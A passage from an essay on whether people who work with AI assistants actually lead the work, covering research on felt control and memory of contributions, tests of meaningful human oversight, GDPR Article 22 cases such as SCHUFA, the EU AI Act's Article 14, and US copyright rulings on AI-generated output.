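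Suppose an assistant shows a writer three sentences and she is equally likely to choose any of them. By the measure used for the loan officer, her choice settles log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the wording. If all three sentences oppose closing the street, her choice settles no uncertainty about which side the sentence takes.

Some laboratory findings suggest that such a menu could make people feel more in control. Bonicalzi and Haggard list the availability of several options among the factors that affect temporal binding. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports three experiments in which making it harder to select an action lowered people's judgements of agency. An assistant that offers a few clear alternatives gives people a choice and makes choosing easy, even if it has excluded the option they would have preferred. But these experiments involved continuous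 control of movement, and choosing an argument may feel different.

People sometimes notice that the options they are offered are influencing them. One of the eight participants in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* felt steered by the system's multiple-choice questions and reported low ownership and authorship. People who start without a firm view may find this influence harder to notice because they have less to compare the result with.

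An AI can also set the terms of a decision without offering a menu. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* examined a sample of 30 requirements that users had introduced themselves but under the chatbot's influence. In 60% of cases, the influence came from a draft or other material the chatbot had provided. In only 10%, it came from the chatbot steering the conversation, for example by offering options or suggesting next steps. The sample is small, but it suggests that drafts may matter more than menus. For example, someone who asks for a shorter third paragraph in a draft has made a real decision, but may never have considered whether the text needed that paragraph.

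Zhang and colleagues think that letting writers decide when to see suggestions preserved some of their sense of agency. The writers in their study received suggestions only when they asked for them, and still felt some ownership of the result, though less than when they wrote alone. But nobody received automatic suggestions, so the study cannot show how much the timing mattered.

Researchers could test the menu explanation by giving people equally clear and well-written options while secretly varying whether the options represent one side or both. If people felt less in control with the one-sided set, they would be noticing the restriction, which would count against the explanation. Kong's claim that AI suggestions lower people's sense of having made the decision themselves would also count against it, if correct.

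### Remembering one's own part

Judgements of control can also change after the work is over. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, begin with two people who have worked on a research project and have to decide who contributed more. Each was present for all of their own work but only some of the other's. If they judge by how easily examples come to mind, both will claim too much credit.

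In a well-known experiment, the partners in 37 married couples each estimated their own share of responsibility for 20 activities, including making breakfast and causing arguments. For 16 of the activities, the two partners' claims added up to more than 100% on average. People also gave an average of 10.9 examples of their own contributions and 8.1 of their partner's. Remembering their own contributions more easily could explain why people claimed too much responsibility even for arguments, which vanity would not explain.

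Working with an AI system may strengthen this bias towards overestimating one's own contribution. A writer remembers hesitating over a sentence and rewriting it, while the assistant produced its version in a second with no visible effort. The bias is also harder to detect than in a married couple, where researchers can add both spouses' estimates of their own shares and see whether the total exceeds 100%. Researchers cannot do this with a writer and an AI assistant, so they need a record of what each contributed.

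Zindulka and colleagues have shown that people forget what came from a chatbot, which is a different problem from remembering their own work more easily. Their participants thought of ideas and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for both steps, one step or neither. A week later, the odds of correctly remembering where an idea came from were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped only with the idea than when the person had done both steps alone. Someone who would normally be right 90% of the time would then be right only about 31% of the time. The odds were 86% lower when the chatbot had helped only with the sentence.

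People also overestimated how well they remembered. But lower accuracy alone doesn't show that they took credit for the chatbot's ideas, because they could also have credited the chatbot with their own.

Other evidence gives only limited support to the idea that people generally claim too much. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) found only partial evidence of egocentric bias for creativity and effort in people's judgements of AI-generated images. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that users of language models feel less responsible for the ideas they generate. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites a study in which people felt more ownership when they had written more of the text. That finding is compatible with overclaiming, since people could know when they contributed more and still claim too much each time.

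A better test would ask half of the participants to list the assistant's contributions before estimating their own share. If people overestimate their share because their own work comes to mind more easily, making the list should lower their estimates.

### Five explanations of one sentence

The explanations lead to different predictions about the writer's sentence on the shopkeepers. She had not thought of the shopkeepers until the assistant proposed the sentence, but she read it before pressing the key to accept it.

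| Explanation | How far she should feel in control of the sentence | Evidence from AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Matching predictions | Fully in control of inserting it, but less so of the idea, which she did not expect | Mixed findings on ownership, but no direct test |
| A thought that comes first | More in control because she read it before accepting it, but less if she is thinking about the assistant as its source | No direct test |
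| Different levels | In control if the finished piece achieves what she wanted, even if she had little control over this sentence | Records of who shapes goals and details, but not of how this affects felt control |
| Choosing from a menu | In control of accepting it, and perhaps wrongly of the range of subjects too | Evidence that suggestions affect content, but little on how menus affect felt control |
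| Memory | More in control later, if she remembers her own work better than the assistant's | Evidence of confusion about sources, but little on whether people remember their own part better |

Her later remark that every decision was hers fits several of these explanations. She may have been thinking of her responses to the proposals, or of the finished piece, which she was happy with. She may also have forgotten that the shopkeepers were the assistant's idea. One remark is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

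Menu selection is the easiest explanation to connect with the results, because the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study shifted towards the assistant's topics though they could reject its suggestions. But the shift shows only that the suggestions influenced them. To show that choosing among suggestions made the writers feel in control, researchers would have to vary the choice writers are given and measure how in control they feel.

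The main experiments on the comparator model and apparent mental causation still involve dots, tones and hands. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, screened 434 papers and found only 27 that examined agency in connection with technology meant to extend people's mental abilities. They also found a lack of objective measures of the sense of agency.

An experiment with a writing assistant could separate the first two explanations by varying whether a suggestion matches what the writer was planning to say, and whether she reads it before or after it enters the text. The comparator model predicts that she will feel less in control of an unexpected idea even if she reads it first. Apparent mental causation predicts that reading it first will make her feel more in control, even if the idea had never occurred to her.

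## What would show that a person leads an AI-assisted process

Even if researchers knew why the writer felt in charge, they would still have to define what it means for her to have led the work. Someone could argue that she led it because she agreed to write about the street, because she could have refused every proposal, or because she will have to answer readers' letters. Each of these facts supports a different claim, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

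### Six meanings of "the human leads"

| What the claim may mean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| She set the goal | A note of what she wanted, made before the AI's first output, and a result that changes when the goal changes |
| She chose among options | A log of her choices, with a record of where the options came from |
| She held a usable veto | Bad proposals that she catches and rejects under normal working conditions |
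| She understands and endorses the result | She can explain it without help, and she stands by it after learning how it came about |
| She answers for it | A rule or agreement under which she has to justify it and put mistakes right |
| She felt in charge | Her own report, collected soon afterwards |

Setting the goal, understanding the plan, having the authority to change it and answering for the result can fall to different people. Suppose a town's head of parks asks an AI system for next year's planting plan. She sets the goal of flowers from March to October for no more than €40,000, and she must answer to the council if the beds are bare in June. But she can't tell one variety from another, so she wouldn't recognise a plan that was going to fail. Her gardener reads the plan, understands it and agrees with it, but has no authority to change it. The town could truthfully say that people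 set the goal, understood the plan and answered for it, although nobody was in a position to stop a bad one.

Endorsement is hard to establish. Researchers could tell the writer that her assistant had a leaning and ask whether she still stands by the piece. A yes would be better evidence than one from a writer who didn't know about the leaning. But she can agree with a conclusion she didn't produce, and writing an argument can move a person's opinion towards it, as it did for Bem and McConnell's participants. The assistant may therefore have partly caused her endorsement.

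Being accountable for the result requires the least from the person, because a company can name an employee responsible for an AI system's decisions without giving her any way to affect them.

Which meaning matters depends on why someone is asking. A newspaper editor who may have to print a correction needs to know whether the writer understands the piece and will take responsibility for it. A researcher who studies how AI affects public opinion needs to know where the argument came from.

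### From felt control to deciding

The simplest argument that the person leads starts from her experience:

1. When I work with the AI, I experience myself as deciding.
2. Anyone who experiences herself as deciding does decide.
3. So I decide.

The weak point is inferring who is in control from who feels in control. Most users of the co-writing system with fake sliders counted the sliders as points of control, and facilitators chose the words without feeling that they were doing so.

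Someone could defend the argument by defining "decide" more narrowly, as giving one's assent. A writer who experiences herself as accepting a sentence may then have accepted it simply by having that experience. The argument is then much harder to refute, but it no longer shows that she led, because people also give their assent when they click "I agree" under terms they haven't read.

A more promising defence is that the feeling is evidence of control, though not proof. People who feel in control usually are, and the factory inspectors reported feeling more in control when their measured contribution was greater. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people feel in control when they are not leading. Suppose people feel in control in 90% of the sessions in which they set the direction and in 80% of those in which the assistant sets it. If the two kinds of session are equally common,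 a report of feeling in control raises the chance that the person set the direction only from 50% to 53%. A report of not feeling in control is more informative, because it lowers the chance to 33%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for writing with AI. They would also differ between products. An "edit" button, a short pause before text appears or a question about preferred tone might make people feel more in control in sessions that the assistant steers, and the feeling would then be weaker evidence that they are leading.

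### From the veto to ownership of the result

Many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed relied on a different argument. They pointed out that they could have removed anything they disliked:

1. I could have rejected anything the AI proposed.
2. If I could have rejected something and I kept it, it is mine.
3. So the result is mine.

A veto can affect the outcome only where the person would notice a reason to use it. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 proposals and can reject any of them. Ten contain something she would refuse if she saw it. She notices six of these but lets one through because rejecting it would mean missing a deadline, so her veto stops only five of the ten.

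Researchers can test whether a person leads an AI-assisted process by asking beforehand what they would refuse, then planting such proposals among the ordinary ones. Rismani and colleagues planted spelling mistakes, but an argument that conflicts with the writer's stated values would better test who sets the direction. The test should also use normal working conditions, because how difficult it is to refuse affects how often people do it. A clerk who has to write a page of justification to depart from a recommendation has the same formal power as one who only has to click, but will probably use it less.

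A veto also applies only to what the AI proposes. The writer can reply that she was not limited to those proposals and wrote nineteen sentences of her own. That is a good reply, but it relies on her power to start something herself, which a veto does not include.

American copyright lawyers have debated almost the same reasoning as "authorship by adoption", the idea that people become authors of a machine's output by deciding to accept it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) sets out both sides. A publishers' association compared a user who keeps entering prompts until the output matches her vision to a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the same user to someone spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, imagined going to a gallery with the idea of an elephant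 at sunset and choosing a picture of one that someone else had painted.

The best precedent for adoption is a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings. The court remarked that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might produce a variation he hadn't intended, and that he could adopt it as his own. But the engraver had made the rest of the engraving himself. The Copyright Office concluded that accepting a machine's output does not by itself make anyone its author.

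A painter and a gallery visitor can both reject a picture, so the power to reject doesn't distinguish them. The painter also makes each brushstroke herself, building on the last one. A user who revises a prompt falls between the two, because she responds to what she saw but the machine may also change everything else in the picture. How much of the previous version survives a revision, and whether the change is the one she wanted, would tell us more about her part than whether she could have rejected the result.

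### From delegation to leadership

Someone who asks an AI agent for a finished product may contribute only a few lines of instructions. Her defenders can compare her to a manager:

1. A manager can lead a project even if other people do nearly all the work.
2. A person who directs an AI system is in the same position as a manager.
3. So a small measured contribution does not show that she isn't leading.

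The conclusion is right about measures such as text share, which measure who produced the sentences or lines of code. But an architect, who designs a building without laying any bricks, has a large influence on it in the sense that matters here, because a different drawing would have produced a different building. Good managers also have plenty of this kind of influence over what gets made.

A person who has little influence at every level is not leading the process. Suppose a publisher tells an AI agent to plan a series of cookbooks, and researchers secretly vary the brief so that half the plans are meant for beginners and half for professional chefs. If readers who haven't seen the briefs can sort the plans correctly, the brief made a difference. If they do no better than chance, the publisher is not leading the project in this respect, even if she appears to be managing it.

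How closely a person working with an AI agent resembles a manager depends on what a manager has to know. A manager needs to know what would count as failure and be able to detect it without relying on the people doing the work, but she doesn't need to be able to do the work herself. A hospital director who has no idea how to repair a heart valve can still find out whether the surgical department is doing well, because she sees death rates, hears complaints and can ask a surgeon from another hospital for an opinion. A person who learns about an AI agent's work only from the agent's own summaries has no such check. She may be well informed if the summaries are good, but she can't tell whether they are.

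To lead a process, a manager must also be able to redirect the work, give it to someone else or stop it while that still makes a difference, and without more disruption than she can accept. If an AI agent has spent three weeks restructuring a company's accounts and nobody remembers how the old system worked, the finance director may still have the authority to stop it but no practical way to go back. She led the project at the start but no longer does, even though nobody replaced her.

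The Copyright Office similarly distinguishes hiring an artist from prompting a machine, because someone who hires a human artist can "oversee, direct, and understand" what the artist contributes. This probably overestimates patrons, since a person who commissions a portrait by letter may understand very little of what the painter does. It may also be too harsh on AI users, who can keep asking for changes. But the distinction rightly focuses on how much the person can find out and change, rather than how much of the work she does.

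American courts have also had to decide when a person who delegates work is its author. In one case, a non-profit organisation conceived of a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but the courts treated these as ideas that did not make the organisation an author. In another, a man who had maps rescaled and printed to his specific directions was the author, because the printer did not change the substance of his expression. The organisation may well have led the sculpture project without being an author, since there would have been no sculpture without it. A court's refusal to recognise a person as the author therefore doesn't show that somebody else was in charge.

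### The value and danger of an inaccurate feeling

Feeling in control may do some good even when the feeling is inaccurate. Designers may therefore have reason to consider it as well as influence, even if it is poor evidence that a person leads the process.

Feeling in control may make people more watchful. A writer who thinks she controls the piece may read each of the AI's proposals more carefully than one who thinks the machine is in charge, just as a driver has more reason than a passenger to watch the road. But the feeling is not enough to keep people alert, since Rismani and colleagues' participants felt in control and still let mistakes through. People who feel in control may even check less, because they assume they would already have noticed a problem.

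Feeling in charge may also make people readier to take responsibility. Someone who feels that a decision was hers has a reason to worry about its effects and to correct it if it goes wrong. A loan officer who feels that the computer refused the applicant may not think it is her job to look at the case again. But feeling in charge can also lead people to accept blame for something they could not have prevented. An employee who believes that she decided will not ask why she was given eight seconds per case, which suits an employer who would rather discuss her carelessness than the time limit.

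Whether a person leads the work can also affect its value to them. Suppose a man writes a speech for his brother's wedding with an AI system and enjoys the evening because he feels that he is finding the words himself. His pleasure is real whoever found them. But he also wanted to say something to his brother that came from him, and whether he did depends on what happened, not on how it felt. If he later learned that the system had supplied the two stories everyone liked best, he might still remember the evening as pleasant but feel that he had lost something.

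The main danger is that a steady feeling of control can hide a loss of influence. Suppose a company asks its claims handlers every three months how much control they have, and the average stays at 8 out of 10 for two years. Over the same period, the share of AI recommendations they change falls from 30% to 3%. The recommendations may have improved, but if the company looks only at its survey, it has no reason to investigate. The handlers won't complain, because they don't feel they have lost any control. They may also be getting less practice at judging claims, which could leave them much less able to work without the system or overrule it, even though they still believe they can.

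### The GDPR and the bank that follows a score

Legislators and courts have had to decide when a person's part in an automated process is large enough to count. One test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

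In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by adding a human at the end of the process. The case is better known by the name of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what was behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

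The Court did not accept that this put the score outside Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so that it plays a determining role in granting credit. Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting the process between them. The applicant could not demand an explanation from the scoring company, because it would not officially have decided anything, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one.

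This test depends on what lenders do when they receive a low score. A bank employee's sincere belief that she weighed each application would not change the result, and neither would her authority to approve low-scoring applications if she never used it.

The responsibility score, which measures how much of a person's choices the advice leaves unexplained, can lead to a different conclusion. The loan officer who always refuses when the system recommends refusal, and approves half of the other applications, scores 0.62, which suggests a substantial contribution. However, her contribution is limited to applicants whom the system favoured, and does nothing for those it recommended refusing. Since Article 22 protects individuals, an average over all applicants would be the wrong figure to use.

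The Court didn't have to ask whether lenders were deferring to the score or independently agreeing with it, because the German court had already stated in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score. In another case, someone would have to produce evidence to distinguish deference from independent agreement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered what an organisation must show when Uber drivers challenged decisions that included fines and dismissals. Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the appeal court overturned the lower court on this point (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Having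 a review team was not enough without evidence that its work made a difference.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped this structural change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. In late November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The existing text therefore still applied.

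### The AI Act and the power to intervene

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the other end. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and lending. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who do the overseeing must be "enabled", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

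- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 mainly tests capacity. Like the usable veto, it demands more than a bare right to say no, because it includes the knowledge a person needs to recognise when to say it. But a person can have this capacity and not use it. An overseer who understands the system, has a working stop button and approves 10,000 outputs in a row may have everything the article requires. Approving them all may even be right if the system is much better than the overseer, as the accurate system was for Douer and Meyer's poor inspectors. Article 14 does not distinguish this overseer from one who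 stopped reading after the first hundred outputs.

One paragraph does require people to act. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by recognising a face, the organisation using it may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

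The duty about automation bias comes closest to a requirement about the overseer's mind, but it concerns her knowledge of a common error, not whether she feels in charge. It is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer can pass a quiz on automation bias and still accept every output because her employer expects her to clear 400 cases in an afternoon, which leaves her too little time to check them.

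Some critics would apply the test to institutions rather than individuals. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes a proposal by Ben Green to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. On this view, the important decision is whether to use the system at all, and someone monitoring it is not in a position to make that decision. The proposal fits the argument from delegation better than Article 14 does, because it places leadership with those who can change the arrangement.

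No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It will therefore be some time before there is evidence on whether Article 14 improves oversight.

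### American copyright and control over expression

US copyright law protects only what a human author has expressed. The Copyright Office applied this rule to AI in its 2025 report and concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors.

The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe and glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image showed a cat in glasses with a pipe, but not the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. The system also filled in everything the prompt left open, including the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

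This second run tests how much the user influenced the image. If one prompt can produce many different images, the prompt leaves much of the result open, and something other than the user has to determine it. Some systems let users fix a number, called a seed, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same image each time. That wouldn't make the user an author either, because she would get the same human hand on every run without having chosen it. The Office similarly says that the issue is the degree of human control, not whether the outcome is predictable. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the layers and moved his own body to apply them.

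Effort doesn't count either. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) recounts that the Copyright Office refused to register it and that Allen sued, comparing his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera. The Office replied that he could have registered the edits he made afterwards. The case was still undecided on 25 November 2026, when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that both sides had asked the court to rule without a trial. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a dispute over a famous internet character that someone made with only seven prompts. On the Office's reasoning, the difference between seven prompts and 600 is irrelevant, because each new prompt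 only produces another chance result.

Other authorities do give weight to this kind of work. The Copyright Office describes a 2023 ruling in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of an AI-generated image because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and later made adjustments. Japanese guidelines list the number of attempts among the factors to consider. The US Supreme Court has not settled how much human involvement is enough. In March 2026 it declined to hear Stephen Thaler's case, but as The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out, Thaler had said that his machine made the picture without any human involvement.

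The Office does recognise authorship where it can see a person's own choices in the output. When an artist gave an AI system her own drawing of a masked face with roses, the Office registered the resulting image, but only for the parts of her drawing still visible in it. It also protected the text of a comic book and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. Tools that let a user select part of an image and regenerate it may give her enough control, depending on the case. *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that such selecting and editing cannot be separated from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, because when a user marks a path in a meadow and asks for a stream, she decides where the water goes but the system still draws it.

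Like the SCHUFA test, the copyright test concerns what a person did, but the evidence must be visible in the finished work. Whether the person feels like the author is irrelevant. Only influence over how an idea is expressed counts, because copyright does not protect the idea itself. Someone who plans every detail of a picture and describes it in a prompt may therefore have no copyright in the image.

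For the writer, the result is almost the reverse. Under copyright law, she is the author of her own nineteen sentences and of any sufficiently creative changes she made to the other nine, but not of the twelve she accepted unchanged. If eight of her nineteen are about the shopkeepers' lost trade, she is the author of all eight, even though the assistant raised the subject and may have turned the piece against the closure.
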